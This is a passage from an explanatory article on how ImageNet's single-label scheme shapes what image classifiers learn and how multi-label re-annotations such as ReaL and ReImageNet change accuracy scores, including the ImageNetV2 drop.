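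But program length depends on the programming language. In a language with basic words for "tench" and "held", the odd property requires a longer description: "tench if held, and otherwise sturgeon". One could also invent a language with basic words for "tench" and the odd property, where "held" would need the longer description. Imafuku acknowledges that his measure depends on the machine that runs the programs, and accepts this because he considers similarity always relative to a measuring device.

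A preference for simplicity could also lead to a feature the designers did not want. A short program that looks for patches of human skin might find most of the tench in the collection, while a program that recognised the fish by its fins and scales would probably be much longer. The social security number is an extreme case, since no set of features is simpler than a single column.

### How far nature limits the choice

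As these objections imply, designers cannot decide everything. They can choose the label, but they cannot make hands uninformative about species in those 100 photographs without collecting different photographs. And if they labelled the photographs by tossing a coin, they could not make any feature help a classifier predict the labels of new photographs.

Natural kinds also give designers a reason to prefer some labels, especially if they don't know how people will use the classifier. A category that supports many inferences is more likely to be useful for an unforeseen purpose. But several such categories may be available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Dupré holds that there are countless real ways of dividing up the world and that people's interests determine which one they use. For example, most people call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies",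 but biologists do not place them in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré considers both classifications legitimate. On his view, the labels used by the fishery and the trophy archive can both reflect real distinctions, even if they differ on whether the hands are relevant.

The argument from natural kinds also applies to only part of ImageNet's label set. It is strongest for animals such as the tench, although philosophers dispute whether even species are natural kinds. It is weak for "bridegroom", "passenger car" and "band aid", which exist because of human customs and needs. Biology determines which body parts distinguish a tench from other fish, whatever the designers think. But people wrote the breed standard that requires a Norfolk terrier's ears to fold over, so they chose both the class and the feature that identifies it.

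## What training on a label set does to a network's features

A label set influences what a network learns through the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the recorded label. Training adjusts the network to reduce this number. The usual loss for ImageNet treats the recorded class as right and the other 999 as wrong, even if the photograph also shows objects from some of those other classes.

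### How one label changes the scores of other objects

A function called softmax converts a photograph's class scores z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded class. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The optimisation algorithm reduces the loss using its gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if a given score rose. For class k the gradient is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all others. Training raises scores with a negative gradient and lowers those with a positive one.

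Suppose a photograph of a desk shows a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. The recorded label is "monitor", and the network gives the three objects probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the monitor, 0.3 for the keyboard and 0.2 for the mouse. Training therefore lowers the scores for the keyboard and the mouse, although both are in the picture. It doesn't change the score for "tench", because the network gives that class a probability of zero. Among the unrecorded classes, training pushes down hardest on the score of the class to which the network gives the highest probability.

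Designers can instead give each class its own yes/no output, with a probability that does not depend on the others. The usual loss for such outputs has the same gradient, pₖ − yₖ, but yₖ can be 1 for several classes at once.

| | Monitor | Keyboard | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with softmax, only "monitor" recorded | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Gradient with yes/no outputs, all three recorded | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

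When all three objects are recorded, training raises all three scores, and the mouse's rises most because it was the lowest. The extra labels cause this change, not the yes/no outputs. With yes/no outputs but only "monitor" recorded, the gradients would be the same as with softmax. In *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet's original labels and got a top-1 accuracy of 77.5 percent with softmax and 77.6 percent with yes/no outputs.

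Other photographs of desks can offset the effect of this one. As Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, if a network sees an image equally often with two different labels, the loss is smallest when it gives each label a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, if half of such desk scenes had the label "monitor", 30 percent "keyboard" and 20 percent "mouse", the gradients would cancel out at the probabilities in the table. A network trained on single labels can therefore give substantial scores to several objects in one picture. But these scores reflect how often each object supplied the label for similar scenes, not whether it is there. The mouse is plainly on the desk, but it gets 0.2 because few such pictures came from a search for "mouse".

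### Why fingers became evidence for "tench"

The network's earlier layers compute from the pixels how strongly each feature is present. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these strengths. The gradient for class k's weight on a feature is (pₖ − yₖ) times the feature's strength in that photograph, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and yₖ is 1 if the photograph has that label and 0 otherwise. Training on a photograph labelled "tench" therefore raises the "tench" weight of every feature present, in proportion to its strength, whether it responds to scales or to fingers. The network can learn to favour scales over fingers only from other photographs that show fingers under another label or a tench without fingers.

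The 100 hypothetical fish photographs from the discussion of mutual information show how this works. Hands are visible in 45 of the 50 tench photographs and 5 of the 50 others. Suppose one feature equals 1 when hands are visible, another equals 1 when the fish has a tench's body, and the untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The total upward push on the weight linking each feature to "tench" is then 50 × 0.5 = 25 for the body and 45 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 20 for the hands. If the untrained network responded half as strongly to the body, because fins and scales are harder to detect than skin, the body's total would be 12.5. The weight for the hands would then grow faster than the weight for the body, even though hands predict the label less reliably.

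Suppose next that the network has learned to use only the hands, and gives "tench" a probability of 0.9 when they are visible and 0.1 when they are not. The push on the hands is now zero. The push on a full-strength body feature is still 45 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 9, and half of that comes from the five tench that nobody is holding. Without such exceptions, the network could bring the loss close to zero by using the hands alone, and the push on the body would shrink toward zero.

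BagNet, a network by Brendel and Bethge, scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so researchers can trace exactly how much each patch contributes. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6 percent on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation photographs for the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. For "tench", these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. For "bridegroom", they mostly showed the place where the suit meets the neck.

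A BagNet cannot use the outline of a whole fish if the fish is larger than a patch, so it may depend on fingers more than an ordinary network does. But when Brendel and Bethge masked the patches that mattered most to BagNets, ordinary networks also became less confident. These masks affected them more than masks based on several standard methods for finding the important parts of an image. Ordinary networks therefore seem to use similar local evidence across ImageNet as a whole.

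### The same images with different labels

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the images, researchers have to keep the images the same and change only what the labels record.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained some networks to name the shape in synthetic images, others the texture and others the colour. They made 100,000 images by drawing 100 versions of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each training set contained 3,430 of these images, chosen so that shape, texture and colour were unrelated.

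They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to read each of the three properties from the network's internal activity. If a decoder succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, whether or not the network uses it for its answer. Decoders did better than chance even on untrained networks. They read colour most easily, then shape, then texture.

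Training made the labelled property easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding was already perfect. The other two properties became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. A network trained on colour labels therefore kept less information about shape than one trained on shape labels, and the labels alone caused the difference. This is the most direct evidence that a label set affects a network's features as well as its answers.

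Hermann and Lampinen also made images in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily each property could be decoded before training. The neglected property was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network. Both properties carried the same information about the label, so a definition of relevance based on mutual information could not have predicted which one the networks would favour.

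In another experiment, one property always predicted the label and a second did so only some of the time. Networks suppressed the second property to about the same degree even as it became more reliable, until it matched the label very closely. At a 90 percent match, it was slightly easier to decode than in an untrained network.

An easy feature can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen replaced the images with strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained an easy feature, which a network can compute as a single weighted sum, and the other half contained a hard one, which no single weighted sum can compute. When the hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time and the easy one only 80 percent, a small network already relied more on the easy one. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. The experiment used 256 training examples and no pictures,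 so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in photographs. If it does occur there, a network could rely more on the fingers than on the fish simply because fingers are easier to detect.

### How much detail coarse labels remove

Hermann and Lampinen found only partial suppression, and larger experiments on photographs suggest that a network can retain much of the information that its labels don't require. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) kept ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs but used WordNet to merge the 1,000 classes into 127 coarser ones. They trained a network on the coarser classes and tested whether its features could still separate the original ones. For a photograph of a macaque, for example, they looked for the photographs with the most similar features and checked whether these also showed macaques,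 although the network had never been trained with that label.

Accuracy on such classes was only about 15 percent lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes. Huh and colleagues call this "rather surprising" and conclude that networks learn fine distinctions when trained on coarse ones. So a network trained with a single "dog" class might retain some information about the shape of a terrier's ears.

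The coarse labels also did little harm when Huh and colleagues used the features as a starting point for other tasks. On an object-detection test, the score fell from 58.3 with 1,000 classes to 55.5 with 127. A network that started without ImageNet training scored 41.3.

But labels can be too coarse. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) describes training a network on 11 classes, one of which combined 118 kinds of dog. The resulting features separated the 1,000 original classes worse than those of a network trained without class labels, only to tell each photograph from the others. In the second network's features, a photograph's closest match belonged to the same original class 42.8 percent of the time. Adding the 11 coarse labels to that network's training raised the figure to 51.4 percent.

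*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of which features a network can fail to learn from coarse labels. In its example, ear shape separates most cats from most dogs. A close-up of fur shows no ears, so a network can classify it only by features peculiar to a breed. These features are rare among dogs overall but common within the breed. A network trained on breed labels can learn them as easily as ear shape, but one trained with just the label "dog" can reach a low loss without them.

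Hong and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a small network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features well and keeps making errors on images that lack them. Trained on fine labels, the network also learns the rare features, and its error rate becomes small on both kinds of image. The model assumes that every class and subclass has its own distinctive feature, so the result shows how fine labels could help if photographs had this structure, but not that photographs have it.

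Hong and colleagues also trained networks on a larger version of ImageNet and then adapted them to ImageNet-1k. Using more classes in the first stage improved the final accuracy. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, got slightly better results on two other tasks with 753 or 918 classes than with 1,000, but they also found that extra classes helped much more on ImageNet itself than on other tasks. A likely reason is that ImageNet-1k, with its 120 dog breeds, tests the same fine distinctions that networks learn from fine labels.

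### Retraining only the last layer

A network can classify a photo of a fish by the fingers holding it, even when its features also contain information about the fish. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether such errors come from the features or from the weights that the last layer gives them. They trained networks in the usual way, then retrained only the last layer on a small set of images without the misleading correlation. On pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have supplied good features of the birds, and the original last layer had given the background too much weight.

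In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same method to examine a specialised form of training that uses information about the backgrounds to concentrate on the worst combination throughout. It reached 90.6 percent accuracy on that combination, against 68.8 percent for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the specialised network reached 90.0 percent and the ordinary one 91.1 percent. The specialised training had therefore mostly improved the last layer's weights rather than the features.

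These results limit what one can conclude from Hermann and Lampinen. Kirichenko and colleagues examine the conflict using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When both halves matched the label in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the digit, and accuracy on mismatched images was 0 percent. Even so, a new last layer could identify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart. When the top digit matched the label in only 95 or 99 percent of the training images, the new layer did well on cars and trucks too. This may be because, as in the fish calculation, a few exceptions are enough to keep pushing the network to learn the harder feature.

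Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that one can construct cases in which networks suppress useful features, but that in many practical cases the features are there. The bird result is weaker support for this than it looks, because the researchers started from a network trained on ImageNet, which has 59 classes of bird, so some of the bird features probably came from ImageNet's labels. Izmailov and colleagues found that this earlier training greatly affects the quality of the features. Earlier training cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the networks in the digit experiments had none.

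Retraining can also fail when one feature responds to two things. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 percent, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 percent.

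Le and colleagues found that some units in the network responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. The last layer can change the weight it gives such a unit, but it cannot keep the response to the lesion and discard the response to the patch. Their evidence comes from maps of where each unit is active, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

Retraining the last layer to ignore the background requires pictures in which the background no longer predicts the answer, so whoever supplies them must already have decided that the background should not count. The same method can serve the opposite decision if the pictures are different. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results when the task was to name the background and the bird was the distraction.

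### Training on several labels per image

Another approach is to correct the labels before training. Yun and colleagues point out that single labels do more harm when combined with random cropping, a standard training technique. In each pass through the data, the network trains on a random crop of each photograph but with the label of the whole photograph. They estimate that 8 percent of the crops do not overlap the labelled object. If a crop of a photograph labelled "ox" contains only a fence, training rewards the network for treating the fence as evidence of an ox.

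Fully labeling 2,000 ImageNet photographs took five experts more than three months, so Yun and colleagues labeled the training photographs with a strong network trained on a large additional collection. The network predicted the classes at each point of a 15 by 15 grid over every photograph, and each training crop got its labels from the part of the grid it covered. Training ResNet-50 on these labels raised its top-1 accuracy on the original validation labels from 77.5 to 78.9 percent.

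They also tested which property of the new labels helped. Several labels without positions gave 78.5 percent accuracy, and single labels with positions gave 78.4. Single machine labels for the whole photograph gave 77.5, the same as human labels, so replacing human labels with machine ones did not by itself explain the gain. The new labels also seem to have changed the features, since accuracy on a test with deliberately misleading backgrounds rose from 25.9 to 34.6 percent.

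Chen and colleagues listed the objects in each of the 1.28 million training photographs. Their program first divides each photograph into regions that look like objects, without using any labels. It then trains a small classifier on the regions that fit the original label. This classifier labels every region, including those the original label did not cover. It found two or more classes in 20.5 percent of the photographs. For training, they used yes/no outputs and kept the original label alongside the new ones.

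Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 2.0 points on ReaL and 4.2 points of mAP on COCO. ReaL is the set of labels Beyer and colleagues collected by having people re-examine the validation photographs. A model gets a point if its first answer is any label accepted for the photograph. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues trained their networks further on COCO before testing them, so a higher score there suggests that the ImageNet labels had produced more useful features.

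Mean average precision, or mAP, measures how well a model ranks pictures for each class. For "dog", one sorts all the test pictures by their dog score. If three pictures contain a dog and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares of dog pictures among the top one, two and four are 1, 1 and ¾, which average 0.92. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes, usually multiplied by 100. Naming both the keyboard and the monitor does not lower a model's mAP if the picture contains both.

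Both headline gains are the largest among five networks. On ReaL, gains ranged from 0.6 to 2.0 points, with the largest taking one network from 84.7 to 86.7 percent. On COCO, the average gain was 2.0 points and the largest was 4.2, from 79.1 to 83.3 percent. The baseline for that 4.2-point gain was an already publicly available version of the network, so small differences in training may have contributed. On the original validation labels, the two largest networks each scored 0.3 points lower after training with the new labels.

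More detailed results fit the desk example. When Chen and colleagues sorted the ReaL photographs by the number of accepted labels, ResNet-50's mAP rose by 0.7 points on photographs with one label and by 3.2 on those with two. They also tried keeping the single labels but reducing the penalty on unrecorded classes with unusually large losses, since these are often objects in the picture. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ReaL only from 84.0 to 84.2 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for the explicit labels.

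Some of the improvement may come from outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues selected regions for their classifier using label grids from Yun and colleagues, and the network that made those grids was trained on 300 million additional images. The new labels also include degrees of confidence, which can convey more of what a strong network has learned than a plain list of objects can. In shorter training runs, though, plain lists still gave two-thirds of the gain on ReaL (0.4 points instead of 0.6).

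In one validation photograph of a tench, the program also found a fishing reel. If a training photograph has both labels, training raises the score for "reel" instead of lowering it. But the program can only choose from the same 1,000 classes, so it cannot add "angler" or "hand". In pictures of people holding their catch, the fingers still have no label, and training still rewards a network for using them as evidence of a tench.

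## Scoring images that contain several objects

The recorded label of an ImageNet photograph depends on which search found it, and sometimes two searches found the same photograph. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 validation photographs are exact copies of training photographs, and that the two copies have different labels in every case. A network that had memorised the training copy's label would be marked wrong for giving that label to the validation copy.

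Top-1 accuracy gives no credit for naming a second object, such as the reel beside a tench, so several groups have labeled the other classes that appear in the validation photographs. These labels are used to calculate multi-label accuracy, which, like scoring on ReaL, counts a model's first answer as correct if it matches any valid label. The groups differed in how they decided which objects to label.

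### The labelled object and the main object

In their study of 10,000 validation images, Tsipras and colleagues also had workers choose the main object in a picture. Workers judged by majority vote that 2,156 of the images contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those (30 percent), most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. Some classes, such as suits and ties or keyboards and space bars, appear together so regularly that the overlap results from the choice of classes as well as from clutter.

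Top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on images with several objects, for every model in the study. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture, so most of it seems to come from the scoring rather than from trouble with crowded scenes. Accepting more labels could also have narrowed the gap by making it easier to be right by luck. Volkov and colleagues found little sign of this with their own labels. EVA-02 gave an accepted answer for 90.7 percent of images with two labels and 92.3 percent of those with six or more. But crowded scenes may also be harder, which could hide the effect of luck.

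Top-5 accuracy was meant to solve this problem, but it mostly allows for a different kind of error. Tsipras and colleagues looked at images where the recorded label was among a model's top five guesses but not its first. For recent models, the first guess named another object in the image in only about 20 percent of these cases.

Models also matched the recorded label far more often than they would by naming one of the objects at random, even when people considered something else the main object. One example is the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet that Prussian soldiers wore. Its photographs often show a soldier in uniform, and "military uniform" is also a class. Workers agreed that the helmet was there but tended to choose the uniform as the main object, while the models still answered "pickelhaube".

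Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a pattern in the dataset. Uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but spiked helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". A spiked helmet is therefore strong evidence that the recorded label is "pickelhaube", even if it fills little of the picture. The researchers warn that such features may not work outside ImageNet. But a person describing the photograph might also mention the helmet first, because it is the unusual part.

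To measure the same tendency, Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the recorded label if it knew every valid label and picked one at random. For "desktop computer", such a model would match 29.9 percent of the time, since most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched 71.1 percent of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling procedure.

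Some of those biases may be harmless. A search for "desktop computer" probably returns pictures in which the computer is prominent, so a model that named the most prominent object would also do better than a random pick. The 650 images from Tsipras and colleagues are stronger evidence of a problem, because their labels don't name the most prominent object.

### What each re-annotation counted

Volkov et al. compare their own labels, ReImageNet, with four earlier sets: ReaL (Beyer et al.) and the labels from Tsipras et al., Shankar et al. (2020), and Northcutt et al. (2021), who were looking for label errors. The share of images with more than one label ranges from 11.0 to 33.3 percent.

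| Labels | Images | How an extra label could get in | Images with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | Crowd workers reviewed labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious | 11.0% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | A model proposed it and crowd workers were sure of it | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | One of 70 models predicted it and a panel of three experts accepted it | 18.3% |
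| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | One of ten models ranked it in its top five and crowd workers chose it for a separate object | 21.6% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | A trained annotator saw the object and drew a box around it | 33.3% |

Northcutt and colleagues' figure is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole, because their images were ones whose labels already looked wrong.

ReaL's figure is low partly because Beyer and colleagues had people check only 24,889 of the 50,000 images. If all six models that proposed labels agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks, so a second object in the picture got no label, however visible it was. For the remaining images, five workers judged each proposed label, and the researchers told them to answer "yes" only if they were 95 percent sure. About 30 percent of the images they checked ended up with more than one label.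 Chen and colleagues, who had people examine a sample, estimate that ReaL misses at least one valid label in 12.3 percent of images.

In the work of Shankar and colleagues, the share of images with more than one label depended on who or what proposed the labels. As Vasudevan and colleagues describe the procedure, the panel reviewed only labels that models had predicted. Those predictions alone gave a share of 18.3 percent. On a smaller set of 1,000 images, five experts also reviewed answers from people. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 30.0 percent from a sample of that size, apparently the same one, which is close to ReImageNet's share.

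The groups also differed on whether one object can have two labels. Tsipras and colleagues told workers to pick a single label per object, so a pair of sunglasses could not be both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", although ReaL allowed this. ReImageNet merges near-synonyms but still labels a woollen cardigan both "cardigan" and "wool", and it labels every agaric a "mushroom" as well. Its 33.3 percent therefore includes some pictures of a single object with two labels.

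These choices have a large effect on accuracy. EVA-02's multi-label accuracy is 84.7 percent on the images that Tsipras and colleagues labelled and 96.3 percent on those that Shankar and colleagues labelled, using each group's own labels. Nearly all of this 12-point gap must come from the labels, because with ReImageNet's labels EVA-02 scores 91.0 percent on one set and 91.2 percent on the other. A likely reason is that crowd workers often cannot confirm a correct breed or species, whereas experts who start from a model's answer can look for reasons to accept it.

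Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a large network's answers to 676 images that were wrong according to the labels of Shankar and colleagues. Five reviewers decided that in 44 percent of cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the recorded label was wrong. One answer was "bagel" for a picture labelled "dough" that showed an unbaked bagel. Another was "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of the same model of taxi there.

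This kind of review almost always raises a model's score, because nobody rechecks the answers already counted as correct. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label goes unnoticed if every model repeats it. They still counted "desktop computer" as wrong for a picture of a mouse, a desk and a monitor with no visible computer.

### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators label the whole validation set from scratch. They worked through related classes in groups and looked at each class's photographs before writing its definition, which sometimes departed from WordNet's. For example, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to contain spikes of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn, so the definition had to account for that.

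The project found that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong. In 1,886 images (3.8 percent), no object belongs to any of the 1,000 classes. Another 4,150 images (8.3 percent) contain at least one object that does, but the original label does not fit. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly distinguish from the horned viper. The annotators confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, information that a classifier cannot get from the pixels.

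ReaL left more images without a label (3,163) because an object counted only if its raters were sure of it. Chen and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of those images contain an object from the list.

Volkov and colleagues first told annotators to label every object they could find. Zooming in on a photograph of a hot-air balloon revealed a minivan and its wheels, and someone found a sock in a photograph of a fountain. Such objects covered a few dozen pixels, and annotators could recognise them only from their surroundings. The number of labels came to depend on how hard the annotator looked, so the researchers changed the rule partway through. Annotators now label the objects that stand out on first viewing. The researchers attribute the high share of multi-label images (33.3 percent) to the original rule, so that figure partly reflects a standard they have since dropped.

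The new rule is also a relevance judgement, because it excludes objects that people can identify only from context. Volkov and colleagues could not apply the rule consistently. Two of their photographs show a white cream on someone's skin. The annotators took one to be sunscreen because the person was wearing a bikini on a beach, and the other to be body paint because the background looked like a festival. The researchers admit that either label could fit either photograph. The beach was part of the annotators' reason for choosing "sunscreen", so a model that uses the beach to give that answer is using some of the same evidence.

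Annotators could also mark an object as "dominant" if a person would notice it immediately, whatever its size. A small hockey puck that draws the eye is dominant, but a doormat that fills most of a picture is not. A picture can have several dominant objects or none.

Another mark records that an object can be identified only by reading text in the picture. Among images with one label, 284 have this mark. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal large language model (MLLM), which takes images as input and answers in free text, scored 91.6 percent on them, compared with 76.0 percent on all single-label images. EffNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored lower on them, at 82.0 percent compared with 88.8 percent on all single-label images. Accepting these labels counts written words as evidence, which favours models that can read.

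### One answer under four rules

Suppose a photograph labelled "pickelhaube" shows a soldier in a spiked helmet and a military uniform, and most people notice the uniform first. Whether "pickelhaube", "military uniform" or both count as correct depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | "Pickelhaube" | "Military uniform" |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | Right | Wrong |
| Any valid label | Right | Right |
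| Dominant object | Wrong | Right |
| Crop around the helmet | Right | Wrong |

The rules also differ in which features help. If any valid label counts, a model can succeed by recognising either object, regardless of which one the search was for. If only the dominant object counts, the model also has to predict which object people would notice first, so an object's position and sharpness become relevant. A crop removes most of that information, along with much of the scene.

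Volkov and colleagues tested ten models under rules like these. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels, SigLIP2-g was trained to match pictures with text, and Gemma 4 is an MLLM.

| Rule | Images or crops | EVA-02 | SigLIP2-g | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 48,114 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Any valid label | 48,114 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 74.9 |
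| Dominant object | 323 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Tight crop of each object | 96,051 | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| Expanded crop | 38,628 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 65.8 |

EVA-02 scores highest on whole images, Gemma 4 on dominant objects, and SigLIP2-g on both kinds of crop. The result for dominant objects is the least certain because it covers only multi-label images in which every dominant object has the same label, and Gemma 4 leads EVA-02 by about 25 images. MLLMs are not generally strong on dominant objects, since Qwen3-VL scored 67.8 percent.

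Volkov and colleagues say that supervised models, the ones trained on ImageNet's labels, lose up to 33 points of accuracy when the scene's context is removed by tight crops, which cover a third of the original picture on average. This drop probably overstates the role of context, because a model has to name only one object in a whole image, possibly the easiest, but has to name every labelled object when tested on crops, including small ones. When the researchers used only the crop of the largest object, EVA-02's accuracy fell by 10.8 points instead of 33.5. When they counted an image as correct if the model recognised any of its crops, EVA-02 scored 92.2 percent, slightly more than on whole images.

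The researchers make an expanded crop by enlarging the box around an object in all directions until it meets another box, so the label set affects what the crop removes. If the tench were the only labelled object in the angler's photograph, the expanded crop would be the whole picture, because the angler has no class and so no box. Even a tight crop would keep the fingers that overlap the fish.

The new labels raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for the three MLLMs, by 2 to 3 points for models that match pictures with text, and by at most 1.2 points for supervised models. EVA-02 gained 0.05 points.

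EVA-02 may have gained so little because it had learned to repeat errors in the original labels. Based on the published figures, it gave an accepted answer on about 42,570 of the images whose original label the annotators confirmed. But it matched the original label on about 43,940 images in total, so at least 1,370 of its matches were with labels that the annotators rejected. That is a third of the 4,150 wrong labels on images that do contain a valid class. The training set probably contains similar errors, which a network can learn to repeat. When the test labels are corrected, the network loses the points it gained by repeating them.

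The MLLMs' gains may be partly circular. In a second round of checking, still under way when Volkov and colleagues published, annotators saw labels that MLLMs had suggested. The researchers hid which model made each suggestion and let annotators ignore the suggestions, but they acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators. In an earlier trial on difficult images, annotators adopted at least part of the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o in about half the cases where it disagreed with them. Some of those changes were surely corrections, but a test that uses suggestions from one kind of model could still favour that kind.

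None of the four rules requires a model to name everything in a picture. Anzaku and colleagues tested whether models could do so by pasting two to nine cropped objects onto a black background and taking as many of a model's top guesses as there were objects. Although the models were trained on ImageNet with one label per image, the best one sometimes named all nine objects. The ranking also changed, with one network placing 56th of 315 by top-1 accuracy on ImageNet but third on these pictures.

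The scores are hard to interpret. The published formula compares the model's guesses with the correct labels across all 1,000 classes, so a model that named nine wrong objects would still score 98.2 percent. The reported scores are around 70 percent, so Anzaku and colleagues must have used a stricter measure.

### The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original validation set. This worried researchers because it suggested the models could not handle even slightly different photographs. Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were a little harder.

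Anzaku and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy drop from the original ImageNet validation set to ImageNetV2 to single-label scoring. By their count, about 48 percent of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16 percent of the original validation images. Single-label top-1 scoring counts valid predictions as wrong more often on a set with more such images. Across their 315 models, the drop was roughly 6 to 14 points with single labels. When any valid label counted, it was roughly 0 to 11 points, and less than one point for 78 of the models.

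The main weakness of this comparison is that the two sets of labels come from different projects. The original images have ReaL labels, which leave out many objects, and the ImageNetV2 images have labels from an earlier project by Anzaku and colleagues. If the ImageNetV2 labels include more of the objects in each image, they would raise both the count of multi-label images and the accuracy on that set. Shankar and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each set and found a much smaller difference in the share of multi-label images, 30.0 percent for the original set and 34.4 percent for ImageNetV2.

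As a rough estimate, if top-1 accuracy is 10 points lower on images with several objects, as Tsipras and colleagues found, a 32-point difference in the share of such images would lower overall accuracy by about 3 points. A 4.4-point difference would lower it by less than half a point, so neither would produce a drop close to 11 points.

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of their network's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct answers or involved faulty labels. The share on the original ImageNet images was 44 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing about half the errors from both sets would shrink the accuracy gap between them by only about half.

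Engstrom and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2020. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets by the share of workers who agreed that a picture fitted its label. With only a few workers per picture, that share is noisy, and some pictures score well by luck. A new set chosen by these scores can therefore be harder than it appears. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

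Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on ImageNetV2 and the original images still differs when they compare images with the same number of labels. Their evidence supports the claim that single-label scoring exaggerates the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2, but not their stronger conclusion that models do as well on it as on the original images. Measuring how much of the drop comes from scoring would require labeling both sets completely under the same rule.

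### New labels from the old list

All these projects add labels only from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, in Chen and colleagues' automatic labels for the training photographs, 78 of the first 100 tench photographs have no label other than tench. The label files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and list the classes in each photograph by number (tench is 0), with a probability for each.

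Two of the others also have the label "lakeside, lakeshore" (class 975), with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, and one has "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades" (class 837), with a probability of 1. These names come from the class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Six photographs have the label "reel". In three, the program found no tench and chose other fish, such as coho salmon or gar, and one of these also has the label "jersey, T-shirt".

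If a test accepted these labels, a model that answered "lakeside" for a photo of a tench in front of a shore would be right, and the water and reeds would be evidence for its answer instead of only background. A model could also earn a point by naming the sunglasses, but still not by naming the person presumably wearing them.

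## How researchers decide that a feature is spurious

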